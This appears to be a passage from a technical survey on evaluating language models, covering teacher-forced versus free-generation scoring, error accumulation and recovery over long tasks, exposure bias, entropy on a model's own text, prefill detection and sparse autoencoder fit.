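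An evaluator that requires every step to match a recording usually underestimates live success. An agent that matches the whole recording would normally succeed live too, but so would many agents that depart from it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore calls offline task success a lower bound, and cites an agent that scored 12% offline and 36% live. *UItron* (2025) also found higher task success live, and attributes it to the agent's freedom to explore and recover from errors. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces the underestimate by merging several valid recordings of each task into a graph, so an agent can follow any recorded route.

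Recordings also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web tasks, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. They built a live replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. Human graders found that four of six agents each completed about 30% of the tasks, while the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%. The paper contrasts these results with reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, but WebVoyager is also live, so the contrast doesn't measure the difference between recorded and live evaluation. WebVoyager also has easier tasks and a less reliable automatic grader.

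### How to rescore a teacher-forced result

1. **Let the model finish.** Use the deployment prompt, chat template and sampling settings, and keep the reference out of the prompt. Let the model generate until it stops by itself, with a generous cap on length. Count answers that hit the cap separately, so that a failure to stop doesn't look like a missing fact. Decide beforehand whether a correct answer followed by a false statement counts as correct.

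2. **Draw several samples per question.** For average accuracy, a handful is usually enough, and adding questions helps more than adding samples. To show that a leak or other rare behavior occurs less than 1% of the time on a given prompt, the evaluator needs about 300 clean samples of that prompt. If the claim is about knowledge, run a baseline model that lacks it.

3. **Validate the grader against human labels.** In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, three rules for extracting answers from the same outputs gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. Wang and colleagues found that string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, while a model they had fine-tuned on only 80 labeled answers reached 96%. The hand-labeled sample should include answers from every method in the comparison, because the grader's errors may favor one of them.

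4. **Report both scores on the same questions.** Add a third run in which the model generates freely but the evaluator cuts the answer at the reference's length. With the same prompt and a suitable grader, the first difference shows the effect of supplying the reference's words, and the second shows the effect of supplying its length.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct average. In Xue and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4o judge agreed with human graders on 86.7% of one agent's tasks, but put its success rate at 39.8% instead of 30.7%. The labeled sample allows a correction. If the grader accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, then:

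true rate = (measured rate − b) / (a − b)

If a is 0.95, b is 0.10 and the measured rate is 40%, the true rate is about 35%. The value of b may rise with answer length. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that one editing method gained more than another from longer outputs, and suggests this is because more varied text has more chances to contain the expected answer by accident. Its scoring methods mostly ranked editors alike, but on one dataset the editor MEMIT ranked first when scored by comparing option probabilities and last under both other methods.

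### When the teacher-forced score is the right one

Some questions are about supplied text. If a system ranks a fixed list of options by their probabilities, scoring those options tests exactly what the system does. Likewise, the chain rule gives the exact probability that a model will reproduce a particular passage.

Base models are another common case, since they haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and may know an answer but fail to present it in a form that a grader can read. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes that comparing log-likelihoods gives repeatable scores and doesn't require the evaluator to extract an answer. The evaluator still has to allow for length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes that every additional token lowers an option's total log-likelihood, so raw totals can favor short options.

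Teacher forcing is also useful for frequent checks during training, when generating and grading thousands of answers would take too much compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) proposes likelihood-based versions of generation benchmarks for this purpose. A team that uses them should also run the full generation benchmark occasionally to check that the two scores still rise and fall together.

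## Measuring whether errors accumulate

A model can score well on short answers and still fail over hundreds of steps, because each step then depends on text that the model generated earlier. One well-known argument holds that this failure is unavoidable. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever came before, and never repairs a mistake. Then:

P(no mistake in n steps) = pⁿ

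If p is 0.99, the model completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. The success rate falls to a chosen level s after this many steps:

horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is 0.99, the horizon for a 50% success rate is 69 steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as one source of the argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693, so a small gain on a one-step test can make much longer tasks feasible.

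The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the first assumption, arguing that mistakes concentrate at a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If a 1,000-token answer had ten key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other 990 never failed, the answer would be right 90% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be right 0.004% of the time.

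Accuracy can also fall faster than the independent-error formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how accuracy changed with output length on repetitive tasks with one right output, and rejected the formula for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short outputs, then dropped to zero more abruptly than an exponential would, so a forecast based on the short outputs would have overestimated accuracy on longer ones.

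### What recovery changes

Suppose a model that is on track makes a mistake with probability e at each step, and a model that is off track recovers with probability r. If x is the share of runs that are off track now, the share after one more step is:

x′ = (1 − x) · e + x · (1 − r)

The share stops changing when it reaches e / (e + r). For an error rate e of 0.01 and a recovery rate r of 0.2, that is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%.

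| Steps | Runs with no mistake so far | Off track, without recovery | Off track, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | nearly 100% | 4.8% |

Recovery shortens the time a run spends off track, here to five steps on average, but it doesn't make flawless runs more common. The 37% is the relevant figure for a password, where one wrong character ruins the result, while the 5% may be more informative for a long conversation.

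Some mistakes are easier to recover from because something outside the language model exposes them. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives syntactic and semantic mistakes separate recovery rates. When an agent writes a malformed command, the software that runs it returns an error message, but a well-formed command that is wrong runs without one. In the paper's model, the loss in accuracy is the share of contexts that contain a mistake multiplied by the damage a mistake does there. The same loss can therefore come from a few harmful mistakes or many mild ones, and the paper checks whether these cases can be distinguished using its data.

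Mistakes may also make later mistakes more likely, which is self-conditioning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple approximation for the error rate at step t:

error rate at step t ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the error rate after a correct history, and c is the amount each earlier mistake adds to the error rate. If q is 0.01 and c is 0.02, the error rate reaches 0.07 by step 100. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

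### Bounds from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's recorded actions. Teacher-forced training is a special case in which the actions are tokens and the expert is whoever wrote the text, so theorems about imitation learning also apply to it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the expert. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, H. Suppose the learner errs at a rate ε in situations from the expert's recordings, and one mistake can take it into situations where it no longer acts correctly. The chance of a first mistake is at most εH, and the learner can then lose the reward of up to H steps, so regret can reach εH². If ε is 0.0001, εH² is one step's reward in a 100-step task and 100 steps' reward in a 1,000-step task.

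The usual remedy was to let the learner act and have the expert label the right action wherever it ended up. If the expert could make good any single mistake at a small fixed cost, this reduced the growth from quadratic to linear. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the learner may not need this interaction if it trains with log loss, the standard loss for language models. When the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, with probability at least 1 − δ:

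regret ≤ 8R · ln(2N / δ) / n

R is the maximum total reward, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of expert recordings. With a maximum reward of 1, a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and a δ of 0.05, regret is at most 0.014. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound.

The proof counts sequences in which the learner and expert disagree at least once. Until their first disagreement, both have the same prefixes, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions. Moving from the expert's prefixes to the learner's therefore adds no penalty for sequence length. However, the bound depends on several conditions.

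| Condition | Without it |
|---|---|
| Some candidate policy matches the expert exactly | Regret can grow with length |
| The learner uses the same weights at every step, as transformers do | The bound can gain a factor of H |
| The maximum total reward stays the same for longer tasks | The bound grows in proportion to that maximum |
| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation | Regret shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n |

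Human writing breaks at least the first and last conditions, because writers choose between many wordings and no trained model matches them exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no candidate matches the true distribution. They measured squared Hellinger distance, which, like total variation, compares the probabilities of whole texts. In some cases, the best candidate is within ε² of the true distribution, but next-token training selects one whose distance grows in proportion to ε²H until it reaches a ceiling. They proved that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token can lead to such growth.

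The results of experiments by Foster and colleagues also varied by task. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps made little difference for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. In their language test, a small transformer learned to close brackets in the right order from the output of another transformer, the expert, and regret increased with length. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the task becoming more complex, since the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew. So errors can accumulate under the theory but don't have to, and like the KL bound, the theory doesn't predict the size of the effect.

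### Early measurements of exposure bias

Measurements from before 2025 used small models and are now mainly of historical interest, though their designs are still useful. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. Each prefix followed a 20-token opening from a real article. Half the prefixes came from the article and half were generated by the model. If the model's own text made its later output worse, the continuations of real text should have been better, and the gap should have grown with prefix length.

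Automatic scores after real prefixes and after the model's own prefixes differed by about 1% or less, and the gap didn't grow with prefix length. Human raters scored quality from 0 to 5. With 20-token prefixes, they gave an average of 3.74 after real text and 3.72 after the model's own text. With 60-token prefixes, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of consistency with the context differed by about 3%, without a clear trend.

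The method could detect the harm done by a damaged prefix. Shuffling the words of real prefixes raised the loss on one automatic score to between 6% and 10%. But the effect of the shuffling faded as the model continued, which He and colleagues called self-recovery. (A later section covers models that revert after a prefill they didn't write.) They also suggest that the model's own prefixes did so little harm because the ones it generates most often should resemble those that were common in training, which it has learned to continue well.

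These results are about fluency and relevance, but a fluent continuation can still contain false statements or wrong sums. He and colleagues also note that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test, because its output would be equally good after any prefix.

*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) questioned whether exposure bias is a separate problem from generalization. Maximum-likelihood training makes the observed text as probable as possible, which by the chain rule amounts to teacher forcing. A model with enough capacity could learn the training distribution exactly by this method, and the prefixes it generates would then follow the same distribution. Schmidt concluded that the problem is generalization to unseen prefixes, judged by something other than likelihood. In this view, remedies such as mixing the model's own predictions into its training prefixes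 work by helping it generalize.

### A failure at the first step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) identified a different problem, which arises during training. The formula pⁿ assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token accurately after a correct prefix. They constructed a task in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to do so.

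The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. For instance, two paths might leave point 7, one going 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and the other 7 → 5 → 2 → 8. The prompt lists the six links in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 8. The right answer is "7 5 2 8".

| Answer supplied so far | Next token | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Work backward from 8 |
| 7 5 | 2 | Look up the link from 5 |
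| 7 5 2 | 8 | Look up the link from 2 |

Only the choice after 7 requires planning. During training, the model quickly learns to look up the other links, because teacher forcing always supplies the previous point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the choice after 7 can teach it to work backward. Training on that one token doesn't reward the model for getting the procedure partly right, so it ends up guessing.

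They trained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With d paths, accuracy was about 1/d (50% for two paths, 20% for five), the same as guessing. When they supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Reversing the answers, so that the model started from the goal and only had to look up each step, greatly improved accuracy.

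In the example above, such a model would get 50% of the answers right, but its teacher-forced token accuracy would be (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 83%. Every failure happens at the first choice, but a researcher might blame the difference on accumulated errors unless they scored each position separately.

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with pretrained models and again got 50%, 20% and 5% for two, five and twenty paths. They then changed only the training text, inserting a later part of the path before the first choice. They still used teacher forcing, but accuracy rose to 100% on all three graphs. On a graph with two longer paths, the best variant scored 50% when it answered directly and 91% when it first generated its own intermediate goal. The failure therefore depends on the order of information in the training text, and teacher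 forcing alone doesn't cause it.

### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate in a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The models were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

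All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns still declined as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline can't come from old mistakes carrying over into new totals.

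A drop in accuracy over many turns could come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. It fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. Since all of these histories had the same number of turns, the additional drop came from the mistakes.

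Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in the context were correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models imitate their earlier answers, much as they learn a task from examples in a prompt. Neither asking the models to check their answers nor having them reason step by step fully removed the effect, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

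The effect was absent in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may let the model treat each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The running-sum task allows this because the prompt still contains every word, so the model can recompute the total.

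Thinking may help less when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that such attempts lowered performance by 10–20%. The new solutions had errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-verification removed the effect.

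A model's accuracy in a clean context may poorly predict which problems it will still solve when the context contains mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured this by having models attempt each problem 50 times with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. After two wrong assistant turns, the rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For the small model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation fell to about zero after ten wrong turns.

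Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found separate effects of mistakes and length within single long answers. Their tasks, such as multiplying matrices, have exactly one right output, so a program can check every part. They altered parts of the answer during generation. Length caused a limited decline in accuracy, while earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. The share of the whole answer so far that was correct mattered most, not whether the most recent part was correct.

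Long tasks with no room for error are still possible. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing MD5, a standard file fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier results. If errors are constant and independent, finishing such a chain half the time requires an error rate below 0.35% per step. To make the arithmetic reliable, the method samples each elementary operation several times and takes the most common result. In principle, if three samples each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least two are wrong only 0.03% of the time. This raises the number of steps the model can finish half the time from 69 to about 2,300.

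### Carried errors and new errors

A single mistake can leave a running total wrong for 100 turns, even if the model does every later addition correctly. An evaluator who compares each total with the true one would count 100 mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) avoids this by scoring several parts of each step separately. In its test, Qwen3-8B without thinking processes a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model increases a counter by one, adds two numbers and reports whether the record's code appeared before. Its own answers stay in the context.

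Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. Errors in the additions and copied codes stayed at around 0.4% per step, but errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after. Serval measured these rates only up to a run's first error of each type, so repeated errors in one bad run couldn't produce the increase.

Even this increase doesn't clearly show that the model became worse at the same task. Repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in a run. For repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The increase came from the more distant repeats and from false alarms, which rose from 1 to 39 even though the number of new codes was similar. False alarms might increase because there are more old codes to confuse with a new one, because the context is longer, or both.

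Serval then tested recovery by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and, 16 to 20 steps later, was still off by 10. When each later message included the correct value, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step. In the two-state model, the recovery rate was close to 0 without reminders and close to 1 with them.

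Adding irrelevant text before each record caused a counter error in every run, while runs without the text had none. The text had no clear effect on the additions. In a later test with the same kind of text, 15 of 20 runs had a counter error when the model got no reminder of the counter's value, and none did when it got an exact reminder. Context from tools or other software can damage one part of a task while leaving another intact, and a single success rate would not show this. The results come from one small model, and the reminders came from a program that always had the correct value.

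### Separating the effects of length and errors

The controlled histories of Sinha and colleagues can be used for any task where a program or a careful grader can check individual steps.

1. Run the model freely in its deployment setup, including its normal handling of earlier reasoning. Score each step against both the true state and the state in the model's own context. A step that is wrong only against the true state contains a carried error, while a step that is wrong against the model's own context contains a new one.

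2. Build histories of several lengths, and for each length make versions with different shares of wrong steps. Keep the format, the difficulty of the next step and the number of tokens the same. Include a version with no mistakes.

3. Generate only the next step after each history and score it. If the model continued for longer, it would add mistakes of its own and change the share that the evaluator had set.

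4. Change one step in some otherwise correct histories and let the model continue. Count how many steps it takes to return to the right state, which gives an estimate of the recovery rate.

Suppose the third step gives these invented accuracies:

| | No earlier mistakes | 20% of earlier steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 steps | 99% | 95% |
| After 100 steps | 96% | 84% |

With no mistakes, lengthening the history from 10 steps to 100 lowers accuracy by 3 points. Mistakes lower accuracy by 4 points at 10 steps and by 12 at 100, so the effects of length and mistakes aren't additive, and an evaluator who tested mistakes only in short histories would underestimate the harm. Detecting small differences also takes many histories, about 900 for each version to reliably distinguish 96% accuracy from 93%.

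To forecast accuracy in free generation, the evaluator weights these figures by how often each kind of history occurs in the free runs. If three quarters of the free runs have no mistakes by step 100 and the other quarter have mistakes in about 20% of their steps, the expected accuracy at the next step is 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 84%, or 93%.

The evaluator can then compare this forecast with the new-error rate at that step in the free runs. If actual accuracy is only 80%, the artificial histories differ from the free runs in some way that affects accuracy. For example, random wrong numbers may disrupt later steps less than the plausible mistakes a model makes itself, or the model's mistakes may cluster in the hardest runs. Replacing the artificial mistakes with ones from the free runs, on matched problems, would help show which explanation is right. The evaluator should resample whole runs when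 calculating uncertainty, because steps within a run aren't independent.

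## Checking whether activations differ on the model's own text

Changing the prefix can alter a network's activations without causing a visible mistake. A finding about activations may therefore fail on text that looks good, so grading the output isn't enough to check the finding.

*Professor Forcing* reported such a shift in a recurrent network that learned to generate audio from recordings of chanting monks. The researchers mapped its hidden states with t-SNE, which plots similar vectors close together. By step 500, the states from teacher forcing and the states from sampling occupied separate regions. The researchers then trained a second network, the discriminator, to identify which mode had produced a given set of hidden states and outputs. They trained the main network both to predict the data and to make the two modes harder for the discriminator to distinguish. The average distance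 between states in the two modes fell from 22.8 to 16.4. On a scale from 1 to 3, listeners rated audio made with this method 2.20 and audio made without it 1.30. The method made no difference for a word-level language model or for speech sequences shorter than 100 steps.

Replaying a transformer's own tokens reproduces the activations it had when generating them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) confirmed this with probes. Any difference between activations on the model's own text and on other text must therefore come from the text itself. Topic, format, length and difficulty can all change activations, so a researcher has to match them before attributing any remaining difference to authorship.

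### Entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured the effect of authorship in chat models, mainly through the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and ln k when it considers k tokens equally likely.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (close to certainty) on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats (roughly an even choice among six tokens) on web pages from the C4 dataset. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of authorship, because only the responses were conversational and had a chat template.

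G. and Lindsey made a fairer comparison using responses to the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", from five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Llama had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. This held whether they put the text in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any template, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

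Llama's responses might simply be more predictable for every model, so G. and Lindsey had each of the five models process the responses of all five. These invented entropies for two models show why that helps:

| | Text by A | Text by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Testing only Model A would show an advantage of 0.4 nats for its own text, but A's text is easier overall. Averaging the advantage over both models gives (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 − (0.2 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.2 nats. If one text is easier for both models by the same amount, or one model is generally more certain, that difference cancels out of the average. In the real data, every model had its lowest entropy on its own responses, a pattern that one set of easy responses can't explain.

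According to the paper's abstract, entropy is 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. But in the paper's comparison of 11 models by size, with format held constant, the advantage on a model's own text was about zero in models with 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama showed almost no difference between the same sets of responses. This is weak evidence about base models, since the chat version had written the responses that counted as Llama's own. A test on OLMo-3 32B is more convincing. The model's developers released a checkpoint from each training stage, and G. and Lindsey measured each one on text it had generated itself.

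| Training stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example responses | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy |
| After DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse responses | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Lower, with a slightly wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

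G. and Lindsey classify supervised fine-tuning and DPO as off-policy methods, so the effect doesn't require training on the model's own samples. They suggest that training on assistant turns makes the model more confident on those turns, which makes its own tokens less surprising, and that this low surprise reduces entropy further.

The system prompt matters too. G. and Lindsey had Llama generate text under eight personas and then process each text under all eight. Entropy was lower when the personas matched than when they differed, and lowest when both were the default assistant. Leaving out the system prompt in a replay can therefore make a model's own text look more like text from another source.

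### How surprise changes entropy

Part of the effect comes from the surprise of incoming tokens. Surprise, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that arrived. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context in which the next-token distribution had entropy H, appended a token, and measured the entropy H′ of the distribution that followed. They did this for 20 tokens ranging from the most likely to much less likely ones, and found a roughly linear relation:

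(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a is the sensitivity to excess surprise, meaning how far surprise is above or below what the model expected. If the model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero and β gives the typical change.

The slope was similar in all three settings, but β was strongly negative for the chat model at the start of a response and near zero for both the chat model and the base model on web text. As an example with invented values, suppose a is 0.2, H is 1 nat and S is 1.5 nats, so the token is more surprising than expected. If β is 0, entropy rises by 10%, to 1.1 nats. If β is −0.4, entropy falls by 30%, to 0.7 nats.

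All the chat measurements came from the first token of a response. An opening word may narrow what follows more than a word in the middle of a web page does, so β could partly reflect the token's position.

The relation also predicts that entropy should fall over time at low temperatures, which favor tokens with below-average surprise. This happened even in the base model, whose entropy fell over passages sampled at temperatures below 1, stayed roughly flat at 1 and rose at a high temperature. A researcher who compares a model's greedily sampled text with human text may therefore mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of authorship.

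### Directions for entropy and surprise

G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama represents uncertainty differently on its own text, since lower entropy in the output doesn't show this. They used eight quantities related to entropy and surprise, such as the surprise of the latest token. For each quantity, they sorted the activations at layer 21 by its value, divided them into bins, and averaged the activations in each bin. The averages formed a curve through activation space.

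They used two measures to compare curves from different settings. The first is the cosine similarity between averages at matching values, measured from the center of each curve. It is 1 if the averages lie in the same direction and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. The second, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether the curves have similar shapes, regardless of rotation.

| Comparison | What differs | Cosine similarity |
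|---|---|---|
| Base model and chat model, both on web text | Training | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for the other |
| Base model on web text, chat model on its own responses | Training, genre, format and author | −0.06 to −0.38 |
| Chat model with its own assistant turns, then with another model's | Author of the assistant turns | "Nearly as orthogonal" as in the row above |

On the same web text, the base and chat models used mostly similar directions, so chat training alone didn't rotate them much. The key control swaps the assistant turns while keeping the model and chat format the same. G. and Lindsey conclude that the change in directions depends mainly on whether the text is the model's own, but they give no similarity figure for this control.

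There are other possible explanations. The replacement turns came from Qwen 2.5 3B, a much smaller model, so they may also have been lower in quality. The bins may also have contained different kinds of tokens. In a model's own text, the uncertain positions might mostly be at the starts of sentences, while in another model's text they might follow odd word choices. The averages would then point in different directions even if the model represented uncertainty in the same way. Comparing bins that contain similar tokens would test this.

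The paper gives conflicting accounts of the curves' shapes. Its main text reports a CKA between 0.2 and 0.5 when comparing the base model with the chat model's own responses, which would mean the shapes changed considerably. Appendix C.3 reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, 0.16 for the entropy before the latest token, and 0.23 for the surprise of the token before that. The appendix is more specific, and its values suggest that most curves rotated but kept their shapes. Either way, a researcher would need to relearn the directions on the model's own text.

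Steering a model along a direction that encodes a quantity may not change that quantity, which is the most important point for anyone who wants to intervene on a model. G. and Lindsey steered Llama along the curve for output entropy, with targets from 0 to 0.93 nats, but actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. Steering over a similar range along the surprise curve moved entropy by about the full range. The entropy directions could therefore be used to decode entropy but not to control it, unlike the surprise directions. The two tests weren't identical, because the entropy steering was stronger but covered 17 layers instead of 40.

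### Prefills that conflict with a plan

A model's own words become off-policy when they are moved to another context. G. and Lindsey tested this with pairs of prompts, one open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one specific (the same request about haggis). In 50 answers to each open prompt, the chat model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before it began answering. The researchers then took the first words of the chat model's answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them after each prompt in the pair.

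Prefills that conflicted with the model's likely topic almost certainly raised entropy. One sentence in the body of the paper reports higher entropy after the specific prompt, where the prefill belongs, but this is almost certainly an error. The figure caption reports higher entropy after the open prompt in all eight topic areas, and the abstract, section heading and discussion agree with it. The paper's explanation for the base model, where the pattern reversed, also fits the caption, since it suggests that the prefill may lower entropy by narrowing an open question.

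A model can also report a prefill explicitly, but it seems to use a different mechanism to do so. G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and afterward asked whether they had. In cases where a prefill followed an open prompt, they replaced the prompt's vectors in the key-value cache with those of the matching specific prompt. Later tokens use these cached vectors to draw information from earlier ones. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topic areas tested. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the other.

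Without a prefill, the same replacement created a mismatch between the stored prompt and the topic Llama had chosen. Llama then falsely reported a prefill in all eight areas, although the best time to make the replacement varied. The replacement could work even after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so Llama apparently makes the comparison only when it gives the verdict. G. and Lindsey also split the effect into a part along the entropy and surprise directions, which left the verdict unchanged, and a part outside them, which reproduced the full effect.

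This may explain an earlier result. According to G. and Lindsey, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that perplexity, a measure of average surprise, poorly predicted which texts the model identified as its own. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's verdict about a prefill as a substitute for measuring its activations. (A later section discusses prefill awareness in newer models.)

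### Whether learned features fit the model's own text

Many findings about activations rely on sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a learned dictionary of thousands. Researchers often train these autoencoders on web text and judge them by the share of variance they explain in the activations and by how much the model's loss rises when the approximation replaces the original activation.

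Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained a dictionary for Mistral 7B Instruct on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text and documents. It explained 69.2% of the variance on the Pile, 62.6% on user prompts and 54.4% on the model's own responses. The loss rose from 1.70 to 1.78 nats on the Pile and from 0.16 to 0.46 nats on the model's responses. The dictionary also used more features per token on the responses, 168 compared with 101, so the poorer fit didn't come from using fewer features.

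The responses came from only about 50 instructions, with greedy decoding. The test didn't include another model's responses to the same instructions, so some of the drop may come from genre. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that genre can worsen the fit even without any on-policy text. The researchers trained dictionaries on the activations of six base models on web text, then tested them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of users' conversations with various chatbots. The unexplained share of variance rose by about 5%. Switching from the base models to their chat versions added another 2–3%. The fit hardly changed for Qwen 2.5, and the researchers attribute this to conversations in the base models' training data.

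One remedy is to train the autoencoder on the model's own text, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried with base models in *FaithfulSAE*. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained autoencoders on the output. They then repeated the training with another random seed and measured the share of features that reappeared. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% with the model's own text, 23% with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, and between 13% and 22% with three datasets of instructions and responses.

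Web text did about as well or better on this measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of features reappeared with the model's own text, 9.4% with the web dataset FineWeb and 10.7% with the Pile. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text was diverse enough to cover what these models had learned, while the models' own samples had too little variety in their opening tokens. But dictionaries trained on the models' own text did better in 12 of 18 classification tests. In five of seven models, they also had fewer features that often responded to random strings of tokens. None of the models had chat training, so these results don't show which text is best for a chat model's dictionary.

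In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took dictionaries trained on pretraining text and fine-tuned them on the Gemma 3 chat models' own responses to real users' prompts. Most of their published evaluations use pretraining text, so anyone who uses these dictionaries to study chat responses still has to measure how well they fit those responses.

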